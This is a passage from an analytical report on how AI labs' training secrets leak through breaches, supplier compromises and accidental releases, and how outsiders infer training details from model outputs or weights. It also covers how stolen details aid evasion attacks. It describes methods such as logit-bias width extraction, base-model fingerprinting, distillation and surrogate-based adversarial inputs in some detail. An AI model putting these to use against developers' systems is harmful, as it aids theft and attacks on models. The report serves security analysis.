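Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. They said anyone at the company with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some of the employees who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about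 security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

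Both sides could be right. The complaints cover several years, and some may describe arrangements that OpenAI has since changed. In its reply, OpenAI refers to "much" of its most sensitive work, without making clear how much remains in the shared repository or what it counts as critical. Even if it has moved the methods a competitor would most want, the repository could still contain data-processing code or configuration details that would help someone design an attack on one of its models.

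The evidence for wide access is reasonably good, even though the witnesses are anonymous. Two news organisations heard similar descriptions of the repository, although some of the same people may have spoken to both. Hacktron's experience partly supports these descriptions, because the accounts it took over gave it a way to read the shared code. The researchers did not check which projects' files they could have opened.

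The monorepo's size and complexity may once have protected it, because an intruder could have spent weeks searching unfamiliar code for the few files that mattered. An AI agent can now do much of that reading. As Plumb explains, a monorepo makes it easier for developers to work across a whole body of code, which they like, but it does not isolate projects as separate repositories do. A coding agent with access to the whole repository is more useful to an employee, and also to an intruder who takes control of it.

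Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including *sandboxes*, the isolated environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, and its president, Greg Brockman, said they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues". He did not name the issues in the published remarks, so it is not clear whether any concerned access to training know-how.

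### Cathedral's route through Anthropic's business software

In early October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that it had got into some of the company's internal systems. Its researchers had tried to break in for several days and failed. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software made by other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Many companies use the same kind of software for sales and administration.

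Cathedral accessed meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report on the incident, some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Those messages matter most here because engineers might have written about how they trained the models or where the models still failed.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human-resources and IT systems. It said these held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records, and that Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. In the statements that news organisations quoted, Anthropic did not address what employees had written about its models on Slack, so it remains unclear whether Cathedral read anything useful about training there.

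The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security consequences and broke Anthropic's rules for outside testers by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Each has a commercial interest in its version. Anthropic has customers to reassure and is preparing to sell shares to the public, while Cathedral sells security services to the US government and recently won contracts with three federal agencies.

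Alex Stamos, who heads information security at another AI company, Cognition, examined Cathedral's findings and considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. An unnamed Trump administration official said that Chinese organisations would probably have little difficulty doing what a new start-up had done. That worry is reasonable, but it is not evidence that anyone else has used the same route, and Anthropic says it has found no sign that anyone else did.

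Anthropic also says that its monitoring detected some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. But the agents had already reached the messages, and an intruder can read a short explanation of a training method in a minute.

Infobae argues that each AI laboratory is now two companies, one that builds models behind strong security and one that pays salaries and makes sales with the same tools as any other business. In its account, intruders get in through the ordinary business and never touch the models. This describes Cathedral's route well, but the two sides are less separate at OpenAI, where Hacktron started at a discussion forum and reached a repository that insiders associate with OpenAI's most valuable techniques. If engineers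 discuss their models on Slack, some of the know-how is also already in the ordinary business's systems.

### What contractors know about a recipe

Developers also share parts of their know-how with outside suppliers. Training a model to do legal or medical work takes examples and judgements that only specialists can provide, and developers often buy these from firms such as Mercor. Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

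Contractors who write training tasks follow instructions about subject, difficulty and form. Anyone who reads those instructions can see what sort of material the developer plans to use for fine-tuning and which skills it thinks the model lacks. Contractors who grade a model's answers use criteria for a good answer. If the developer uses the grades in reinforcement learning, the criteria describe part of the reward signal in plain language. Suppose graders must mark down any legal answer that cites no case. Someone who knew this could guess that training had pushed the model towards citing cases, and might test whether it sometimes invents one.

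A single contractor sees only a small part of the training recipe. Contractors do not normally need to know how the developer mixes their work with other data, how much of it survives filtering, or in what order the training stages run. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor has also not told its workers whose model they are training. This makes it harder for a contractor to use what they know against a particular target.

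The supplier has to know which customer ordered each project, and it presumably keeps the instructions, completed tasks and correspondence together. Someone who broke into its systems could therefore match the instructions to a developer, which most of the workers could not do. A supplier that serves several leading laboratories may also hold parts of several training recipes.

### The breach at Mercor

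At the end of March 2026 Lapsus$, a group that extorts money from companies by stealing their data, claimed to have taken four terabytes from Mercor. The company confirmed a breach and traced it to LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting applications to AI services. Attackers had used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the tool, which stayed available for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands" of organisations affected. The people who tampered with LiteLLM may not have set out to target Mercor, let alone its customers.

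Much less is certain about what the thieves obtained. Lapsus$ posted samples that included Slack messages, records from a ticketing system and videos of contractors interacting with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor had not confirmed that the samples were genuine or that the group had four terabytes of data, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Fortune reported that the thieves may also have accessed customers' datasets and information about confidential AI projects, and Mercor did not comment on this.

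Futurism concluded that the theft very likely exposed sensitive information from the companies that hired Mercor. That is plausible given what such a supplier holds, but the samples do not prove it. A video of a contractor at work might reveal a customer's grading criteria, or only the contractor's face and voice. Outsiders do not know which projects the stolen files covered, so they cannot tell whether the files described a training method in enough detail to copy or attack it.

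Mercor's customers took precautions before they knew what had been taken. Meta paused all its work with the company indefinitely, according to a WIRED report republished as *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Other leading laboratories began to reconsider their work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects with the company but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data.

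The thieves allegedly wanted $1 million for the data, without offering exclusive rights. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, notes that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the files contain finished work from many projects, a buyer would get it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to produce. But he adds that it is unclear how much of the haul is such work or secrets about the customers' processes. The price might be low because the sellers had little of either.

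Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach, but *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July the company was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. Investors' confidence is only weak evidence that the laboratories lost little, because investors may not know which of a customer's methods the files contained. The laboratories that could judge their losses have commercial reasons to keep their findings private.

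### The accidental publication of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, while Mercor was dealing with its breach, a security researcher named Chaofan Shou noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a coding assistant that runs on a programmer's computer and can edit files and carry out tasks there. Someone had left a debugging file in a routine update, and the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that contained the source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

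The archive held nearly 2,000 files and more than 500,000 lines of code. Shou's announcement on X drew millions of views, and within hours other people had copied the code to several public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the update, but by then GitHub users had made more than 40,000 *forks* (linked copies) of the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

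Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Most of the facts are undisputed, since Anthropic confirmed the release and anyone could inspect the files. The distinction between an error and a breach matters for assigning blame, but anyone who wants to study the code can do so either way.

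The code contained implementation details of the software around the model, including the agent's architecture, its connections to other tools and the logic it uses to carry out tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Engineers soon worked out how the assistant operates and found signs of unreleased features. A reader of the code would learn how Claude Code presents a task to the model and handles the reply, but not how Anthropic trained the model, such as how it chose training data or set reward signals.

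An attacker could still search a close copy of the tool for mistakes by running it in private before approaching a real user. Anthropic can change the code in any update, but it cannot take back what people learned about the overall design, which is likely to change more slowly than individual files.

This was Anthropic's second accidental disclosure within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model with the internal names "Mythos" and "Capybara". An outsider who knows an internal name can recognise it in other leaked material and sound more convincing when approaching an employee, though such a draft is unlikely to help anyone build or attack the model directly.

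### Entry points, exposure and later use

In the table, "later use" means any use of the material after someone obtained it, whether to compete with the developer or to attack its systems.

| Incident | Entry point | Knowledge exposed | Evidence of copying | Evidence of later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messages, early 2023 | Internal messaging system | Staff discussions of AI designs, reportedly including details of GPT-4 | Sources told the New York Times and Reuters that the hacker took details | None reported |
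| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Public forum, then a fault in OpenAI's sign-in system | Read access to the shared code repository | Researchers deny downloading code; OpenAI found "limited reads" of metadata and code changes | None reported; the researchers alerted OpenAI the same day |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, reported October 2026 | Business software from outside suppliers | Meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some reportedly about advanced models | Anthropic confirms access to some systems; Cathedral says it kept access to a minimum | None reported; Anthropic found no sign of other intruders |
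| Mercor, March 2026 | Malicious versions of LiteLLM | Possibly customers' datasets and project details; Mercor has not confirmed this | Lapsus$ posted samples and claimed four terabytes | Alleged offer for sale at $1 million |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Debugging file in a public update | Source code of the coding assistant | More than 40,000 forks on GitHub | Engineers analysed how the assistant works |

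## Working out training details from outside

A model's answers and weights contain traces of how its developer trained it. Outsiders can study the answers if they can use the model, and the weights if they can download it, so a developer can lose some secrets without a break-in or a disloyal employee. How much an outsider learns depends mostly on what they already have. Early research recovered exact settings from small systems and one exact measurement from commercial language models. More recent methods are better at showing which public model a company started from than at showing what it did afterwards.

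### Solving for a hidden setting

Some cloud services train a model on a customer's data but do not reveal every setting they used. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) showed that a customer could calculate one of these settings from the finished model.

Many algorithms choose a model's weights by making this total as small as possible:

total = error on the training data + λ × penalty for large weights

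The penalty discourages the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. The hidden setting, λ (lambda), determines how much the penalty counts. Finding a good value is expensive because the service has to train the model many times, each time with a different value.

When the total is at its minimum, its slope (or *gradient*) is zero, so the error's slope plus λ times the penalty's slope must equal zero. Someone who knows the data, the algorithm and the learned weights can calculate both slopes, which leaves λ as the only unknown.

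Ridge regression, which penalises the square of each weight, gives a short example. Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight w, and the training data are x = (1, 2) and y = (2, 4). Without a penalty, w would be exactly 2. With one, the algorithm minimises

(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)² + λw²

The slope of this expression is −20 + 10w + 2λw. Setting it to zero gives w = 10/(5 + λ), so a penalty of λ = 1 produces a learned weight of 10/6, or about 1.67. An outsider who sees that weight can rearrange the equation to get λ = 10/w − 5 = 6 − 5 = 1.

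A real model has many weights, and each gives an equation for the same λ. Wang and Gong looked for the value that best fit all the equations. They also tested whether a service could protect λ by rounding the weights before releasing them. In the example above, rounding w to 1.7 would give an estimate of 0.88 instead of 1. Rounding made the estimates less accurate for every algorithm they tried, but the estimates for some algorithms remained very accurate.

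They tried the attack on Amazon Machine Learning, which disclosed neither the weights nor λ. They trained a model on 3 per cent of their training data, recovered its weights by querying it, calculated λ, and used that value to train on all the data. This cost $0.16, compared with $1.02 when Amazon searched for λ using the full dataset, and the two models' accuracy differed by less than 1 per cent.

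The attacker had to know the training data, the algorithm, and either the weights or a way to recover them. In the Amazon test, the data belonged to the customer. Someone studying a commercial language model normally has none of this. The attack also recovers only λ, and it works best when training ends very close to a minimum, whereas developers usually stop training large language models well before that. It therefore matters more as proof that a finished model can preserve an exact training setting than as a threat to today's leading laboratories.

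### Predicting a network's design from its answers

An outsider who does not know the algorithm used to train a model can try to identify it by comparing the model with others whose training is known. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh and colleagues (2017) trained thousands of small networks to read handwritten digits, varying how they built and trained each one. They then trained a *metamodel* to predict 12 attributes of a network from its answers to 100 images. The attributes included the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used.

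On networks it had not seen, the best metamodel was right 80.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 34.9 per cent for guessing. It picked the correct training algorithm out of three in 79.3 per cent of cases, so an outsider could infer part of a network's training recipe, as well as its architecture, from its answers.

These results depended on having the probability that the network gave to every digit. When a metamodel was given only the network's first choice for ordinary images, its average accuracy fell to 39.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. A service that returns less detail in its outputs therefore reveals much less about its model.

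The researchers also tested 19 larger networks that classify photographs. Using 100 images, a metamodel correctly identified a network's design family, out of five, 90.4 per cent of the time. This made a later attack slightly more effective. Altered images fooled the target 85.7 per cent of the time when the researchers aimed them at the predicted family, compared with 82.2 per cent when they aimed them at several families at once.

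This method is hard to use on a leading language model mainly because it needs many trained models as examples. Training 10,000 digit readers took 40 days on a single graphics processor. Nobody outside a few companies could train even a handful of models the size of GPT-4, let alone thousands. A metamodel can also identify only the attributes its makers thought to vary.

### Measuring a language model's width

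*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses a mathematical property of the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. This method needs no such collection of examples.

Before producing each token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's *width*, or hidden dimension. The final layer then converts this list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the open LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

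Because all the scores come from a much shorter list, they cannot vary freely. If a model had a width of 2, every set of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two underlying sets in different proportions, so an outsider who had seen the scores for two prompts could normally write the scores for any third prompt as a combination of them. With a width of *h*, this becomes possible after *h* prompts, so the number of independent sets of scores gives the width. In matrix notation, the scores Q equal the final layer W multiplied by the internal lists H, and the *rank* of Q (the number of independent sets) cannot be greater than *h*.

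Commercial services did not provide complete sets of scores. OpenAI's programming interface (API) returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the missing scores by combining these two features. With OpenAI's permission, they measured five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
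|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper when a customer can both adjust scores and see them, so the researchers proposed, among other defences, forbidding requests that do both.

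A model's width is a clue to its total size, which OpenAI had declined to publish for GPT-4. But the final layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes slightly further by showing how the same kind of data can reveal a bottleneck just below the final layer, if the model has one. Neither result reveals what data the developer used or how it ordered the training.

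### Finding the model underneath

Many companies build products on models published by others, and identifying such a model can be much easier than measuring an unknown one. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2 without naming its base. Within hours a developer known as Fynn found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a response from Cursor's API, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The name pointed to reinforcement learning and to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

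Cursor confirmed which base model it had used, and Moonshot described their commercial arrangement as authorised. A Cursor executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The name showed that Cursor had used reinforcement learning, but not which problems or rewards it had chosen. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, on the same base. An attacker could therefore have used Kimi K2.5 as a free but rough surrogate for both versions.

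An outsider may be able to identify a model from its answers alone, without relying on a careless label. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and recorded how often each answer came up. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of tests, compared with 1.1 per cent for guessing. A hidden system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. When Parikh checked 96 services that offered open models, 92 matched the model they advertised. One that claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4.

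Showing that one model descends from another is harder. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker modified an existing model, for example by further training, rather than training one independently from scratch. Palmyra X5 shows the difficulty. Its maker, the company Writer, has not named a base model for it. Among the 94 models, Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match in their answers. Parikh says this shows that the two answer alike, not that one came from the other. Similar training data might also explain the match.

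*AdaptPrint* (2026) reports tracing two fine-tuned models back to Meta's Llama 3.1. The same method needed only two queries to identify GPT-4o mini as the model behind a public chatbot. The chatbot's page already named the model, so the researchers could check the result. Some other techniques need more than a model's answers. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes one that compares activity in the hidden layers of two models, which a developer of closed models would not let an outsider see.

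All these methods need access to the base model for comparison, so they cannot trace a product back to one that its developer never released.

Bills can also reveal something about how a product works. Parikh's one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o but 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7. The extra text was the same every time, which suggests a long set of standing instructions. Parikh could not read this text. The requests went through a reseller, OpenRouter, so he also could not tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

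### Estimating the training data

Several recent methods try to estimate a model's data mixture. One starts with the *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. Developers commonly build a tokenizer by repeatedly joining whichever pair of symbols appears most often in a sample of text. Different kinds of text, such as computer code and French prose, have different common pairs, so the order of the joins contains information about the sample. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes how an outsider can repeat this process on text from each likely source and estimate each source's share of the original sample.

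This method needs only the tokenizer and some sample text, but it recovers the data mixture the developer used to build the tokenizer. The developer may have trained the model on a different mixture.

Other methods need the weights, so they work on open models or stolen ones. *WARP* (2026) estimates how much of a fine-tuned model's data came from each subject area. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) looks for substitute data that would be as effective for fine-tuning as the original. This method requires the outsider to have the weights from before and after fine-tuning and to know which training algorithm the developer used. Substitute data might be enough for a rival, but it would not necessarily contain the flaw an attacker is looking for in the original dataset.

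The results are much rougher when an outsider has only a model's generated text. The method in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) correctly identified the subject area of the fine-tuning data in 23 of 36 trials, and the wider of its two confidence intervals runs from 42 to 86 per cent. Even a correct answer gives only a broad subject, while someone planning to poison a training run would rather know whether a particular website or document was in the data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes that kind of detection as known to be difficult for language models.

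### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

A rival may not need to know how a model was trained if it can copy what the model does. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. It is often legitimate. Google, for example, uses it to make its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger ones. But the leading American companies forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing products.

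In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts might not have stood out on their own. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that one network allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with unrelated traffic.

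According to Anthropic, MiniMax carried out over 13 million of the exchanges, focusing on coding and tool use, while Moonshot focused on tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude evaluate answers to provide a reward signal for reinforcement learning. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts against Gemini.

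These are allegations by competitors. The figures for Claude depend on Anthropic's own judgement of which exchanges were distillation attempts, and outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Similar accounts from three companies make it more likely that something of the kind happened, but they do not confirm the numbers or show how much the accused firms gained. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that the gain is hard to measure from outside.

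Even a successful distillation campaign would copy a model's behaviour but leave most of its training recipe unknown. A model trained on Claude's answers may learn to write similar code, but the answers do not reveal which data or training stages produced that skill. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that distillation can speed up or replace some training steps, most often by generating data, but cannot be used to steal a model wholesale.

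The alleged use of Claude as a judge comes closest to copying part of a training recipe. With enough of its verdicts, a rival could learn which answers Claude prefers and train its own model towards the same preferences. But the rival would still not know what criteria Anthropic had used to shape those preferences.

Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, but she doubts that it is the only or even the main reason they stay close behind American ones. She warns against basing policy on the assumption that China's progress comes only from theft, because its scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". Her caution seems right, since a company that could not design and run its own training would have little use for 16 million exchanges.

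### Secrets that leave no trace in the model

Outside inference starts from an existing model, so it cannot recover an experiment the developer abandoned or a research idea the developer has not yet used. An employee or a stolen chat message could reveal either.

The causes of a model's behavior are also hard to infer from outside. If a model knows oddly little about a subject, the developer's filter may have removed the relevant pages, its sources may never have contained them, or fine-tuning may have taught the model not to discuss them. More queries might make one explanation more likely, but the filtering code would show whether the filter was responsible and the exact threshold it used. Wang and Gong point out that two different algorithms, each with its own setting, could in principle produce identical weights. Nobody could then tell from the model which one the developer had used,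 but a configuration file would record it.

Someone who wants to poison a training run needs to know where the data will come from before the developer collects it, when there is no finished model to examine. They could examine an earlier model and guess that the developer will use similar sources again. But to learn of a change in advance, they would need an insider or an internal document from the developer or one of its suppliers.

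## Tailored inputs against a model whose construction is known

An attacker can mislead a trained model without interfering with its training by finding inputs that it misclassifies, which researchers call *evasion*. The input might be a malicious program that an antivirus product labels as safe, or a photograph of one person that a face-recognition system identifies as someone else. The attacker usually starts with an input that the model classifies correctly and changes it as little as possible, because people might notice a heavily altered photograph and a heavily altered program might stop working.

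An attacker who has the target's weights can calculate which small changes to an input will have the most effect. An attacker who has only a stolen recipe or a few implementation details instead builds a surrogate model, prepares the input on that, and hopes it also fools the target. An attack that does so is said to have *transferred*. Knowing how the developer built the target helps the attacker build a surrogate that makes the same mistakes.

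### Why an attack on one model works on another

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and x the list of features, the score is w·x. Suppose a spam filter uses two features, with weights w = (3, 4), and blocks any message that scores above 8. A message with features x = (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, so the spammer has to lower the score by at least 2 to get it past the filter.

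The length of w, written |w|, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A change of size e made directly against w lowers the score by e|w|, or 5e, so the smallest change that gets the message through has size 0.4. It turns the message into (1.76, 0.68), which scores exactly 8.

A spammer who does not know w has to use the surrogate's weights instead. If these are at angle t to w, a change of size e lowers the score by only e|w|cos t. With surrogate weights of (4, 3), cos t is 0.96, and the change has to be about 4 per cent larger than the ideal one. If cos t is 0.3, a change of 0.4 lowers the score by 0.6. The spammer then needs a change of 1.33, which is 3.3 times the ideal size and more likely to spoil the message.

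A cosine of 0.3 is still much better than guessing when a model has many features. For example, a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and a random direction among that many features typically has a cosine of about 1/28 in magnitude. Half of all random directions also move the score the wrong way.

Most models are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over a small enough change. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this to extend the calculation to other models. They replaced the score with the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model is, and the weights with the loss's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input makes the loss rise fastest. If g is the target's gradient and s is the surrogate's, a change of size e prepared on the surrogate raises the target's loss by approximately

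e (s·g) / |s| = e|g| cos t

An attacker with the target's own weights could raise the loss by e|g|, so the cosine is the fraction of that increase that a transferred attack achieves.

The formula also shows that transfer depends partly on the target alone. If |g| is large, small changes to the input have large effects, and even a poor surrogate may be good enough. Demontis and colleagues add that the surrogate needs to be stable. If its weak points change whenever the attacker retrains it on a slightly different sample, an input prepared on it probably exploits a quirk the target does not share.

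The researchers tested these ideas on models that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and never queried a target while preparing an attack. Surrogates whose gradients were better aligned with the target's produced more effective attacks. Simple surrogates generally worked better than complex ones, because they were more stable. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the images did about as well as those trained on all of them.

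Some targets had weaknesses that the attacker could exploit without knowing about them. One *random forest*, a model that combines many chains of yes-or-no tests, checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, a change no person would notice, and reversed the test's result. A second set of experiments on a detector of malicious Android applications confirmed the main findings, though random forests were much harder to fool there. In these experiments, the attacker could only add features to an application, so that it would keep working.

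Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a small amount of similar data can mislead most of these classifiers while knowing almost nothing about them. This suggests that a stolen recipe would add little, but their models were small, each had only two possible answers, and any mistake counted as a success for the attacker. An attacker also cannot measure the alignment between a surrogate and a target whose gradients are hidden. Knowing how the developer built the target lets the attacker choose a surrogate that is likely to be close instead of guessing.

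### Which kinds of knowledge matter most

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured the cost of missing different pieces of knowledge. They objected that experiments usually treat an attacker as knowing everything or almost nothing, whereas a real one may know some parts of a system well and others not at all. Their FAIL model describes an attacker in four respects:

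- *Features*: which of the properties that the model examines the attacker knows about
- *Algorithm*: how much the attacker knows about the learning method, including the model's architecture
- *Instances*: which training examples the attacker has
- *Leverage*: which features the attacker can change.

Of the four, only leverage concerns what an attacker can do rather than what they know. For example, a malware detector might use a score for a program's reputation among other users. An attacker who stole the detector's design would learn that the score existed but would still have trouble improving it.

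The researchers applied a well-known evasion attack to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The attack had to make the network classify an image as a particular wrong digit. The researchers ran 100 attacks under each of 11 conditions, and the table gives most of the results.

| Limit on the attacker | Success on the attacker's surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
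| About a third of the features unknown | 67% | 3% |
| Nearly two-thirds of the features unknown | 86% | 7% |
| Surrogate has one layer too few | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate has half the neurons in some layers | 82% | 20% |
| 30% of the training examples missing | 93% | 18% |
| Can change only 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Can change only 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Can change only 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

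Knowledge of the features mattered most of the three kinds, but with 100 attacks per condition, a difference as small as that between success rates of 7 and 10 per cent could be chance. It is clearer that any missing knowledge greatly reduced success. An attacker with the right architecture and 70 per cent of the training examples succeeded less than a quarter as often as one who knew everything.

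This seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues, who built their surrogates with little knowledge of the target. The difference probably comes partly from the attacker's goal. A rough surrogate may be enough to make a model give any wrong answer but useless for making it give a chosen one, which is harder. If so, stolen details are most useful to an attacker who wants a specific result, such as being taken for one particular person.

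The surrogates also made attacks look more effective than they were. When the surrogate had one layer fewer than the target, the attacks fooled it 99 per cent of the time but fooled the target only 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who prepares in private therefore can't rely on the results and has to test the input on the real system, where the developer might notice.

Suciu and colleagues also tried a poisoning attack of their own, and hiding features did not protect every model from it. Against a malware classifier, its success rate fell from 50 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge to 12 per cent or less when some features were hidden. Against an image classifier, it succeeded in 70 per cent of cases with full knowledge and in 63 and 71 per cent with some features hidden.

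The image experiments simulated hidden features by cropping the edges of pictures, which is a crude substitute for a secret such as a reputation score. The malware experiments were more realistic, because the attacker's surrogate lacked 40 or 80 per cent of the real detector's features. Both results are hard to apply to a language model, because users write much of the text it reads. The closest equivalents of hidden features are probably the parts of a product hidden from users, such as the system prompt and any filters that check a request before the model receives it.

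### Attacks through a public base model

Many developers copy most of an existing model, *freeze* the copied layers (leave their weights unchanged), and train only the last part on their own, smaller dataset. This is a form of *transfer learning*. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, studied what an attacker gains from knowing which public model the developer used and which layers it froze.

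Each layer of these networks takes its input only from earlier layers. Suppose a developer builds on a public model and freezes the first 15 of its 16 layers. An attacker can download the public model and run the same 15 layers privately. If an altered photograph of one person produces the same values at layer 15 as a photograph of another, the last layer will give both photographs the same output, however the developer trained it. In practice the attacker can only get close to the same values, because the alteration has to be too small for people to see.

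Wang and colleagues built four image classifiers and attacked each one without using its final weights or training data. The targeted tests used 1,000 pairs of images, and an attack succeeded only if the model gave the second image's label. In the untargeted tests, any wrong label counted as a success.

| Task | Base model | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
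| Recognise 65 people's faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Recognise 1,000 people's irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Identify 43 traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Identify 102 kinds of flower | ResNet50 | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack worked best where the developer had changed the base model least. The four tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that freezing was responsible. A test on the face model provides better evidence. Targeted success fell to 1.2 per cent when the researchers prepared images to match the public model's values at layer 10 instead of layer 15, using the same base model.

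Knowing a single detail of the training recipe therefore raised the attacker's success rate by about 90 percentage points. But service providers often publish which layers their tools freeze, and an attacker who doesn't know can try one layer after another. Wang and colleagues could also identify the base model from a few test images if the developer had retrained only the last layer.

An attacker with the base model still needed this method. When the researchers instead used a standard attack designed to make the base model mislabel images, fewer than 0.3 per cent of the altered images fooled the new models. The base model and the new models had different final layers, so their boundaries between categories were in different places.

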